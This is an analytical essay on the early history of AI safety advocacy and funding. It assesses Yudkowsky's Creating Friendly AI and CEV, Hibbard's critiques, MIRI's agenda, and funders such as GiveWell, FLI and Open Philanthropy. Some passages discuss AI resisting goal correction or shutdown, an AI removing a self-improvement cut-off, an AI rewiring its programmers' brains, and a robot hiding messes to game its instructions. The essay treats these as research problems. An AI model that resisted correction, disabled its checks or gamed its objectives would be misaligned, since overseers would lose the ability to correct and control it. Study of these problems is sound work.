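If this argument is right, acceptance should have grown gradually before anyone in power made a decision, as specialists discussed the idea, objected to it and prompted revisions. If the lack of a proposal was the obstacle, there should have been little movement until a finished plan appeared. There was some movement without one. By 2009 a panel of leading researchers had spent months on questions that previously had been discussed mainly by futurists and novelists, and by 2013 some of the most-cited people in the field had estimated the probability of catastrophe. Horvitz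 and Selman mentioned public interest in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and a forthcoming film of it, as part of the background to the panel. Advocates with no policy proposal had therefore helped to get the subject discussed, although the panel's main response was to reassure people.

The argument is hard to test because no one has specified how many years softening up should take, so either twelve or thirty years without a decision would fit it. It also depends on specialists having something to work on. Kingdon's process begins when specialists read a draft and start objecting. That process had hardly begun for these ideas, because Hibbard had sent his draft only to a mailing list and the Institute kept much of its research agenda private.

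Softening up may therefore explain why a good proposal from 2001 would not have succeeded by 2013. It is a poor defence of having no proposal, because if acceptance takes a decade or two, advocates need to circulate a first version that much sooner.

### Funders who accepted the risk

The best reply to all these arguments is the example of people who were already persuaded. In June 2010, before his interview with the Institute, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off the subject. He had also got to know the Institute's president and shared many of its supporters' values. The remoteness of the danger and the Institute's low status had not stopped him from taking the problem seriously, but he still did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

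In the comments that August, he said he had discussed many ideas for directly reducing existential risks and was not convinced that any would do more good than ordinary charitable work. He would have put a lot of money into a project that cut the chance of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent. He wanted work with tangible results in the short or medium term, because such results would test whether the people doing it were right. In January 2012 he still held these views. He added that the Institute's representatives had since implied that it could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

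The missing-proposal view explains this better than its rivals do, but a budget alone would not have satisfied Karnofsky. He doubted that anyone could estimate the Institute's chance of success, and he compared giving to it with falling for "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly doesn't exist. A plan with early, checkable results would have partly answered this objection by giving him something to base an estimate on.

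Money might also have mattered less than the reply assumes. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a research group that collects AI forecasts, reports that respondents changed their forecasts by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding. According to Goertzel and colleagues, many respondents thought progress towards general AI depended on breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. If AI safety research was similar, more money could have paid researchers' salaries but would not have produced the breakthroughs.

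Shulman's account of asteroids supports the reply. He told GiveWell that advocates had been highly successful in getting governments to spend money on the asteroid threat, another improbable catastrophe familiar from science fiction. Governments could expand known methods, and there was no danger that a bad policy would make an asteroid impact more likely. But the campaign had other advantages. Its advocates included professional astronomers, and in 1994 the world had watched a comet strike Jupiter.

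Shulman also described potential donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where their money will do the most good. Some of them prioritized the long-term future but were not yet working on existential risk or funding such work, and he thought a "lack of trusted recommendations" might be the reason. He expected many of them to be interested in contributing if GiveWell recommended something in the area. GiveWell could have given the Institute some of the credibility it lacked, but its staff first needed a specific project to evaluate.

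## Whether Creating Friendly AI and CEV were ready solutions

Anyone who wanted a specific project from the Institute before 2013 would have started with two documents by Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI* was a design for an AI that could correct mistakes in its own goals. Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) described what such an AI should ultimately try to do. How much a reader could have done with either depends on the technical content, most of which is unrelated to policy.

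### Goals that can be wrong

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make mistakes when they told an AI what to value. He therefore spent little of the document listing good values and most of it describing an architecture that could recover from bad ones. But an AI with fixed goals has a reason to resist correction. In his example, an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. If they succeed, its future self will pursue only two of the three, so the AI's current goals favor stopping them.

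*Creating Friendly AI* proposed a solution called "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its stated goals as uncertain beliefs about something outside itself. At first, that something is roughly what the programmers meant by "Friendly". A correction from a programmer is then evidence about the real target, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

Yudkowsky worked through an example with numbers. An AI is considering some action and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is Friendly. The programmers usually comment on such actions, occasionally make mistakes, and are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, the AI expects the following:

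| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unfriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly (90,000 cases) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unfriendly (10,000 cases) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance it is Friendly, given the response | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

If a programmer types that the action is unfriendly, the AI's confidence in it falls from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it drops the plan. Over 100,000 cases, an AI that acted on its first guess would be wrong 10,000 times. One that acted unless told not to would be wrong 1,009 times, because nobody would stop 1,000 bad actions and a programmer would mistakenly stop 9 good ones. An AI built this way has no reason to disconnect the keyboard, since that would make it worse at reaching its target.

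The calculation works only if the AI trusts its programmers, and at first it trusts them because they have told it to. Yudkowsky acknowledged the circularity but thought it harmless as long as the programmers were reliable. He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough. An AI that understood its goal as satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that everything satisfied them. And an AI that could predict everything its programmers would say would learn nothing from hearing it, so it would lose its reason to listen just when it became most powerful. He relied on two further features to cover that stage.

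### Learning why people judge as they do

The first of them, "shaper/anchor semantics", was meant to give the AI the sources of people's moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves. A "shaper" is anything that influences what someone values, from an explicit principle such as equality to a habit of mind such as wanting a reason for every exception. If someone proposed that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half, most people would reject the idea because nothing about a surname seems to justify the difference. An AI that had learned this habit could reject the proposal without being told to, along with many others that its programmers had never thought of.

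The AI could also correct its programmers. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both factions want fewer accidents. A programmer there might tell an AI that driving on the left is right. If the AI found that she believed this only because she had the wrong accident figures, it could keep her goal of preventing accidents and discard her conclusion. A programmer could use an "anchor" to mark something she was confident of but couldn't fully explain. The AI would then assume that a good reason might exist and look for it.

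*Creating Friendly AI* has no method for finding shapers. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI question its programmers and reason from known facts about people, and mentioned that a very advanced AI could scan their brains. He expected a young AI's guesses about moral philosophy to be useless, or right only by coincidence. He also thought the AI might still be too weak at such reasoning when it first became able to improve itself rapidly.

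"Causal validity semantics" went further by having the AI regard its own code as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions, and look for places where something had broken the chain. For example, if a programmer types "Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can learn that her intention matters and the typo does not. Bugs and bad designs are errors of the same kind. In principle, the programmers could even decide that the whole theory of Friendly AI had been a mistake, and the AI would rewrite itself as they should have written it.

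To do this, the AI needs to know which causes count as valid. Yudkowsky proposed the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, then pointed out that the rule has no starting point. Human values came from evolution, which had no purpose, so applying the rule strictly would make them all invalid. He thought the AI could use its values as a whole to judge each one, much as a thoughtful person does, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on this. He called the general conclusion very tentative and expected it to become more reliable in a year or two, once people were building research systems.

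All three features were meant to lead an AI to the same final values no matter who programmed it. Yudkowsky divided each human mind into traits that nearly everyone shares, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. The AI would set aside its programmers' personal beliefs and combine the shared traits of all humanity. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would add up. Until the AI had combined these traits, it would respect what individuals wanted for themselves.

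### What a developer could have done in 2001

Yudkowsky told AI projects when to add each feature. An AI would need uncertain goals once it could work out that changing its goals conflicted with achieving them, and the remaining features by the time it understood its own design. He said a non-profit like the Institute should add as much as the AI could use, as early as possible. A company that seriously expected its AI to surpass people should add features one step before they were strictly necessary, and teach the AI the tenth of the moral content that provided nine-tenths of the benefit. He believed programmers could already add uncertain goals to any system that stored its goals as explicit statements.

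Yudkowsky's most practical recommendation was a cut-off for programs that improve themselves. He had in mind programs like Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat designed to revise its own rules of thumb. If such a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, a counter would alert the programmers once it had made 50,000 without a human check. The program would then stop improving itself, and if the count still reached 51,000, it would save its work and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a relatively mundane programming problem and wanted the cut-off in every self-improving system, whatever its purpose. He conceded that the counter would miss a small number of very large improvements and that an advanced AI might remove it.

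The counter is the closest thing to a ready solution in *Creating Friendly AI*. The document specifies who should act, what code they should write and what number should trigger it. The proposal was specific enough to enforce, since an inspector could have checked for the counter, and Yudkowsky later demanded the same of Hibbard's proposals. But hardly any programs of the time improved themselves, and Yudkowsky presented the counter only as a stopgap. It also appears about 190 pages in, so someone skimming for a proposal could easily have missed it.

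Yudkowsky's only estimate of the effort was that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. He based this on a general impression that there was little to do compared with building a mind, and did not break the work down into tasks or hours. Nobody knew how much work the rest of the AI would take, so a tenth of it could have been almost any amount. The forecast also covered only the programming needed to install Friendliness once somebody understood it, and left out the work of inventing the theory. In the same passage, he wrote that Friendliness might require "great depth of understanding". A company might have found the ratio reassuring, but a donor in 2001 would have been paying for that understanding, for which there was no estimate.

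### The Guidelines and their undefined terms

The Institute published a companion text, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, for people building AI. In the preface to the longer document, Yudkowsky described the Guidelines as the Institute's recommendations, which developers were free to ignore. They included features that developers might soon need so that their systems could be made safe later. The Institute hoped one day to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", who would help other projects apply its ideas and sign any confidentiality agreements they required. Until then, its only available expert was Yudkowsky, who could not sign such agreements because he was going to lead the Institute's own project.

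In his 2003 critique, Hibbard raised political objections to the Guidelines and also complained that four of their numbered design recommendations depended on terms that the Institute had not rigorously defined. These terms included "valid" and "good" in the fourth recommendation, "programmers' intentions" in the fifth and "mistaken" in the seventh. He looked for definitions in *Creating Friendly AI* and in a shorter summary of its features, and found that the Institute had left the programmers or the AI itself to define the terms. A wealthy organisation could therefore define them to suit its own interests and still claim to be following the Guidelines.

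This was a serious fault in a text meant for other developers. Yudkowsky's examples make "mistaken" clear enough for a typing error or a wrong accident figure, but not for a case in which a company tells its AI that the programmers intend it to maximise profit. His final definition of Friendliness would rule that out, since not all humans share the wish to enrich one company. But Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligent AI could apply the definition, because it would have to know most of humanity well enough to break their minds down into layers. An outside engineer could not have used the definition to check a weaker system.

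Someone defended the Guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. He and Yudkowsky were closer on this point than they seemed, because Yudkowsky had written that the AI would need some correct moral content to begin with. Yudkowsky's interim rule about respecting people's wishes was a loosely worded attempt to supply that content.

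Hibbard also argued that probabilistic reasoning could not produce intelligence without experience and reinforcement learning. He was right about how AI would develop, since the leading systems of the 2020s learned from enormous amounts of data and then from reinforcement. Yudkowsky's most usable feature required a list of goals that a programmer could mark as uncertain, and these systems did not contain one.

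### What CEV proposed

The 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" replaced the final definition of Friendliness and left the rest of the theory unchanged. Yudkowsky introduced the new definition with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

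Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone alive. In the essay's words, it is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky added that people should be imagined as having matured together, since they influence one another. The AI would act only where it could predict these wishes and where they agreed with one another. He intended this arrangement to be temporary. The AI's first job would be to find out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

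Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how far an AI should trust its predictions. "Spread" is unpredictability. If someone might turn out to want several different things, the AI should keep that person's options open. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about not getting a banana but would not want it if it came. Muddled wishes count for less, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now.

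Distance and spread were supposed to weaken positive instructions much faster than prohibitions. If people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not make everyone eat it, but it might still prevent anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

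Yudkowsky told readers under the heading "Dire Warnings" in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" not to try implementing the idea themselves, because he was describing what he wanted and not how to achieve it. He had declared the text obsolete two days after writing it because he had confused a method for deciding on a future with a description of a pleasant one. He now thought most of the rules about agreement belonged only to the description. He left them in to show that he was still working on the problem, and said he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

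Yudkowsky also discouraged discussion of CEV. Anyone who wanted to argue on the SL4 mailing list about what CEV would decide first had to donate to the Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a permanent pass. He thought such arguments were fun but useless. He exempted anyone pointing out a problem or discussing the technical side, which covered the most valuable criticism. But softening up consists largely of people talking about where an idea would lead, and few members of an ordinary policy community would have paid to do that.

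### The steps nobody knew how to take

Yudkowsky openly acknowledged that the proposal did not specify its central step. The AI would take what it knew about Fred's brain, do "something complicated", and produce Fred's volition. When a reader asked how this would work, he replied that the AI should estimate what would happen if someone gave each person new knowledge, a year to think, or fifty years to mature. This explains what the AI should estimate, but not how to program any part of the estimator. Yudkowsky thought ordinary programming would be hopeless for this, and expected to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

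Several of the remaining steps were also undefined:

- Learning facts, thinking for longer and becoming a better person could lead to different results depending on which came first. Yudkowsky allowed the AI to try a second order if the first produced no agreement, but did not say which two orders he meant.
- He gave no formula for spread, muddle or distance, called all three ad hoc, and expected to replace them.
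- A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious. Avoiding such simulations might bias the result, and he told readers to ask him again in a year.
- Infants and people with severe brain damage might not have wishes that an AI could extend in the way that most adults would want.

The lack of a method would matter less if people could recognise the right answer, as mathematicians can check a proof they didn't know how to find. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He was not sure whether one would be necessary, and thought it would be difficult to arrange safely. He also guaranteed that something about even a good future would horrify present-day people, as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge would therefore have to approve some outcomes that seemed appalling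 and reject others, and Yudkowsky gave no rule for telling them apart.

Hibbard granted in 2005 that CEV was an improvement and no longer relied on the undefined terms. (He called it "CV" because Yudkowsky was using the name "collective volition" on the mailing list in June 2004.) But he thought people's predicted wishes were unlikely to agree. Yudkowsky had allowed for that by letting the AI conclude that humanity wanted nothing in particular and shut itself down. Hibbard asked how this would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI by another method, especially if the Institute's supporters had been told to keep out of politics. Yudkowsky's essay has no good answer, because shutting down the safe AI would leave the world with the other designs.

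Hibbard also asked what would guide the AI while it was still learning enough to work out humanity's wishes. The essay does not address this, and the interim rule from 2001 comes closest to an answer. His other technical objections were weaker. He called Yudkowsky inconsistent for saying that other people's AIs would mistake drawings for smiles while his own would recognise a scream. But Yudkowsky was proposing that the AI predict people's regrets from a model of their minds, not that it be rewarded for silence. The essay does not explain how the AI would build an accurate model. Hibbard also read it as describing a final state of history, although Yudkowsky had called CEV a starting point.

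By then the Institute also planned to prove mathematically that an AI would keep its main goal as it modified itself. Hibbard objected that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system contains true statements that it cannot prove. He concluded that a provable AI would probably be less capable than people. That does not follow, since engineers can prove a particular property of a program without proving every truth of arithmetic. He noted, more persuasively, that the Institute had published no details of the plan.

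### What the Institute later said about making it precise

The gap remained eight years later, when Muehlhauser listed a mathematical version of CEV as an open problem. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the main problems as the great difficulty of implementing it and the possibility that human values do not converge. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had identified roughly the same problems at the start. The article also refers readers to a follow-up paper by Nick Tarleton, subtitled "A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics".

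A later restatement gave CEV a smaller role in the plan. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, published on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky wrote for, describes CEV as something to do with an extremely advanced AI if one is "extremely confident" of being able to align it on complicated targets. On this view, the alignment problem must be solved before CEV can be used. Yudkowsky had said something similar in 2004, when he wrote that Friendly AI required keeping a goal stable while the AI modifies itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a framework in which the chosen goal does not accidentally wipe out humanity. He thought the third requirement was the hard part, and CEV addressed only the second.

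### Scoring the two documents

The table applies Kingdon's five conditions to each document and records whether it specifies who should act, what they should do and how to tell if they succeeded. The row on cost covers both whether it would fit within a budget and whether the document states a figure.

| Test | *Creating Friendly AI* and the Guidelines | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Partly: uncertain goals and the counter were within reach, the rest was not | No: the central step had no method |
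| Fit with prevailing values | Partly: it treats people equally, but the AI may overrule its makers | Partly: everyone counts, but no right is guaranteed |
| Cost | Partly: a low ratio, but no sum and nothing for the research | No figure |
| Public acceptance | Untested; Yudkowsky expected hostility to AI | Doubtful; he expected the outcome to shock people |
| Receptive officials | None sought | None sought |
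| Named actor | Yes: AI projects, including companies | Partly: the team that builds the first such AI |
| Named task | Yes, arranged by stage, though many terms are vague | A final task with no first step |
| Test of success | Only for the counter | Perhaps a Last Judge, at the very end |

On values, a legislature used to constitutional protections would have found CEV hard to accept, although it might seem well suited to a democratic country. Yudkowsky insisted that programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and asked what rules he would want members of al-Qaeda to follow if they were building an AI. The same principle stopped him from writing in a bill of rights. He accepted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and would go no further than letting someone switch the AI off before it took effect.

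By these criteria, CEV was not a ready solution. Nobody could have adopted it in 2004, and its author said so. *Creating Friendly AI* did better because it addressed people who could act on it and included a few things they could do. For instance, a government agency could have added a page of text making the counter a condition of its research grants. But the agency could not have adopted the whole design without first knowing how to build a general AI.

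### Whether a direction was enough

Few research programmes would pass these tests in their early years. A defender of the Institute could say that a research agenda only has to point in a useful direction and attract people who will work out the rest. On this view, vagueness is a temporary drawback, and a detailed plan written in 2001 would probably have addressed the wrong kind of AI. By this standard, the documents should be judged by what other people built on them.

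*Creating Friendly AI* and *CEV* influenced the choice of research question. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) challenged scientists to develop systems with human-friendly values that they provably keep while improving themselves. This is very close to the aim of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and it had now appeared in an academic journal. Roman Yampolskiy worked at the University of Louisville, so at least one university researcher had taken up the idea, although his co-author, Joshua Fox, was a research associate of the Institute.

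Ben Goertzel is a more revealing case because he was building an AI himself. He called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years, and Yudkowsky printed this praise at the front of the document. Eleven years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that no method of guaranteeing Friendliness seemed likely to be possible, and they looked for ways to improve the odds instead. Goertzel still used the term and was still concerned about the problem, but he had not come to share the Institute's hope of a guarantee.

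No AI project appears to have built a working system on the architecture in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Alex_Altair's wiki entry of the same title put the architecture's features into plainer words but added no mathematics or code. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right, "not even close", though he could see the foundations of CEV in it.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a simple mathematical game to show that a machine uncertain about what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off. This is close to the argument behind external reference semantics, one part of Yudkowsky's design. The Berkeley researchers reached the result through economic models of cooperation and presented it in a short paper that others could check, criticise and extend. Yudkowsky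 already had the table of probabilities in 2001. If he had published that part separately, as a small formal problem, specialists would have had something definite to object to fifteen years earlier.

The documents were even less effective at recruiting. Yudkowsky continued to work largely alone for years, and the Institute later found many of its staff through LessWrong. Neither document contained a problem for a newcomer to solve. Yudkowsky advised readers of the essay to study the background sciences and the technical side of Friendly AI, but the technical material was mostly unpublished, so a mathematician who followed his advice would have been no closer to knowing where to begin.

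The Institute's leaders eventually saw this as urgent. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky described the strategy as bringing together people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. He said he next needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook.

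## Whether support followed once the agendas became concrete

MIRI published something close to Yudkowsky's planned list of open problems at the end of 2014, and other groups soon followed with their own lists. Spending on AI safety almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, which is roughly what we would expect if a lack of proposals had held the field back. But machine learning was also improving quickly, and a widely read book had just introduced the subject to people who had never heard of MIRI. Judging whether the agendas contributed to the increase therefore requires looking at the order of events and the reasons funders gave.

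### A price list in the summer of 2012

On 1 June 2012, three weeks after Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser posted the index to a series of proposals, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012). He wanted each post to describe something a donation could buy and what it would cost. He had been arguing for two of the ideas, the list of open problems and a set of short scholarly articles, since the spring of 2011. The series still looks partly like a reply to Karnofsky, and one reader cited the critique as a reason to go ahead with a project.

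*A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012) gave the most detailed cost estimate. It proposed that the Institute produce an online encyclopaedia of about 110 articles, one of them on regulation. Over two years, this would cost $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers, and $30,000 for the website. The total of $462,000 was close to what the Institute spent in 2011.

Other projects were much cheaper. The Institute had recently given the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write a paper introducing one of its ideas about decision theory, and Muehlhauser suggested commissioning more papers in the same way. A summer programme for mathematically gifted school pupils would cost about $30,000.

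The more ambitious projects often had no price. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser was still working out the cost of sponsoring mathematics and programming contests, and he had no cost estimate for part of *Building the AI Risk Research Community* (2012). He also gave no price for a team to develop a Friendly AI. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) called for people good enough at mathematics to win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad who were also altruistic, trustworthy, unusually rational and committed to reducing the risk from AI. Muehlhauser thought there might be almost nobody like this in the world, so the Institute would have to find mathematicians and train them. A donor could not tell how many people this would involve or how long it would take.

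Readers had practical objections. One pointed out that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive, so a donor needs to compare it with the alternatives. Another doubted that the Institute's managers could handle more than about twice its current income. A third wanted large-scale government funding, directed by the Institute and similar groups, and had started a website for a political action committee to campaign for it. The second reader replied that government money came with onerous disclosure rules.

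The Institute's staff improved more than 120 pages of LessWrong's existing wiki instead of building a new one, as a commenter had suggested, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The same newsletter announced a fundraiser with a matching target of $115,000, slightly below the $125,000 of two years earlier. Publishing prices had evidently not led the Institute to expect much larger gifts. This is only weak evidence against the missing-proposal view, because most of the priced items were for writing and recruitment, and nobody had yet published the research agenda that critics had asked for.

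### From movement-building to mathematics

In the newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He said that after 12 years of mostly building a movement, the Institute had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. Five months earlier, he had said that it had neither the money nor the mathematicians for a serious team. The Institute put most of the proceeds from selling the Singularity Summit into a fund for that team, and a new organisation took over its rationality training.

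The Institute had just tried a different way of working, in which four people, including Yudkowsky and the mathematician Paul Christiano, spent a week in November 2012 on a single problem related to Friendly AI. They wanted to find out whether it was tractable and how large a team should be. They estimated that their result was worth one to three papers, and by the following October Christiano had presented a developed version at Harvard and was preparing a journal article. Work on a defined problem had reached a university audience, as few of the Institute's earlier writings had. MIRI held more workshops in 2013.

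The Institute also gave Hibbard, its old opponent on regulation, a $1,000 prize for a technical paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and made him a research associate.

Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI in October 2013 because he often found its strategy hard to understand. In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Muehlhauser said that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategy research and attracted more able people. He also thought nobody else would do the technical work. Yudkowsky cared less about outsiders and wanted a community that would do the research itself. He had never had much hope of handing finished results to some unknown AI project 30 years later.

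MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the participants' disagreements. One was how far MIRI had to develop a problem before others could take it up. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, thought a description in English would be enough, because academics know how to turn such descriptions into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to make a problem so precise that it was already 50 or 80 per cent solved. On his view, donors would have had to pay for years of preparation before outsiders could contribute, whereas on Amodei and Steinhardt's view MIRI could have published a useful list long before 2013.

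### MIRI's agenda and the problem of the box

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's technical research agenda at the end of 2014. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director the next year, recalled in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein drafted the agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers.

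Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, which they defined as "concrete" and open to immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out methods for proving that software works correctly, which many people were already studying. It had to help make AI safe in particular, since research that made AI more capable in general might bring dangerous systems sooner. Finally, it had to be a problem that people could not safely leave to an advanced AI.

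Six topics met these criteria. Four concerned reliable reasoning: how an AI should learn about a world it is part of, how it should choose between actions, how it should handle logical uncertainty, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two were how to keep an AI open to correction and how to teach it what people value.

Logical uncertainty is the easiest to try out. Imagine a box with one opening at the top and two exits below. Inside, a complicated arrangement of levers and ramps sends a ball to the left or the right. Standard probability theory assumes that people know everything that follows logically from what they know, so someone who knows how the machine is built can't be unsure where the ball will come out. But a real person or computer may have the complete blueprint and no time to trace the ball's path. The problem is to work out what probability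 they should give to the left exit.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an approach that considers every combination of true and false answers that has not yet led to a contradiction. Suppose L is the statement that the ball comes out on the left, and F is the statement that a certain lever falls. If the four possible combinations have equal weight, the probability of L is 50 per cent. The reasoner then works out that the ball must go left if the lever falls, which rules out the combination in which F is true and L is false. L is true in two of the remaining three, so its probability rises to 67 per cent. If the reasoner later proves that the lever falls, only one combination is left and L is certain.

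The equal weights are easy to choose for two statements, but a general method needs a rule for weighting infinitely many. Soares and Fallenstein report that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a desirable rule in 2013, and that two other researchers then proved no computer program could approximate it. Unlike *Creating Friendly AI*, this account let a mathematician see what people had tried, why it had failed and what would count as progress.

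The agenda also restated an old question from that document in a form other people could work on. MIRI's "shutdown problem" was to design preferences that would make an AI shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the button being pressed. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 that an AI uncertain about its goals would accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein objected that if its programmers had made a mistake in how it handled that uncertainty, such an AI could still resist their attempts to fix it.

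The agenda named tasks but gave no costs and no order in which to do them. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that most of the work of making a real system safe could not begin without a design for one, so to keep the work tractable they looked for problems that almost any advanced AI would face. People could start on these immediately, but an outsider might reasonably ask whether solving them would make much difference to the systems that companies eventually built.

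### Musk's gift and the proposals that followed

The largest sum went to a newer organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group that Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying research priorities covered economics and law as well as computer science. They included checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification is the right one, protecting the system from attack, and keeping people in control of it. Many signatories could agree to this agenda without accepting Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

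Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, and FLI invited applications for the first $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that nearly 300 applicants responded and 37 projects received money. Three projects were about how an AI could learn what people want by observing them, and Fallenstein won a grant for work at MIRI. Others dealt with AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. According to *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, a new strategic research centre under Bostrom received $1.5 million.

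Musk committed the money before any of these people had submitted a proposal. He had accepted that the problem was serious, and researchers then wrote proposals in response to FLI's offer of money, as they do when a government science agency announces a new programme. The simplest version of the missing-proposal view reverses this order. But FLI had to describe the kind of research it wanted, and it drew on MIRI's agenda for a longer survey of possible topics, so the earlier work helped it write the invitation.

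The applications had a clearer effect on Open Philanthropy, which had made AI a priority cause in March 2015. Its staff read them, concluded that $6 million would not fund all the good ones, and added $1,186,000. They could not have reached that conclusion without specific projects to assess. They also hoped that a successful first round would encourage mainstream academics to stay in the field.

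The application process discouraged some researchers. On the advice of expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that it was more likely to fund requests for less than $100,000. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that the application was too much work for so little money, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was underrepresented among the winners. Deep learning was then the branch of AI making the fastest progress.

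### A list for people who trained neural networks

In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano, Chris Olah and two other researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded six months earlier. Their example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't cover vases, cover a mess so that it no longer saw one, or learn by experimenting with a wet mop near an electrical socket. It might also need more supervision than people had time to give, or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it had trained. The paper related each fault to existing research and suggested experiments for the systems of the time.

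Amodei and Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that academics could work from a description in English, and they had now written one. Researchers took up the paper's problems even though they were far from half solved, which supports Amodei and Steinhardt's side of that dispute. But the paper had an advantage that MIRI lacked in 2001 or even 2010, because neural networks that exploited flaws in their instructions now existed. A student could reproduce the problem on a computer and try to fix it.

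Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* calls "Concrete Problems" a landmark and lists it alongside the opening of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the creation of the Partnership on AI by large technology companies, and the Obama administration's studies of AI. These all happened in the same year, so the paper's own influence is hard to isolate. It did not immediately attract a large programme of grants. In early 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an AI Impacts article by Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, still described MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project. Farquhar thought the field needed more senior AI researchers who could lead work on "Concrete Problems" and similar agendas.

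### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

MIRI's agenda had its most thorough outside examination in 2016, when Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy sought reviews from its own technical advisers and eight outside academics, and Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

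Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's agenda was less promising than other research Open Philanthropy might support. It compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less certain about the agenda's value than about MIRI's progress, and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be very useful.

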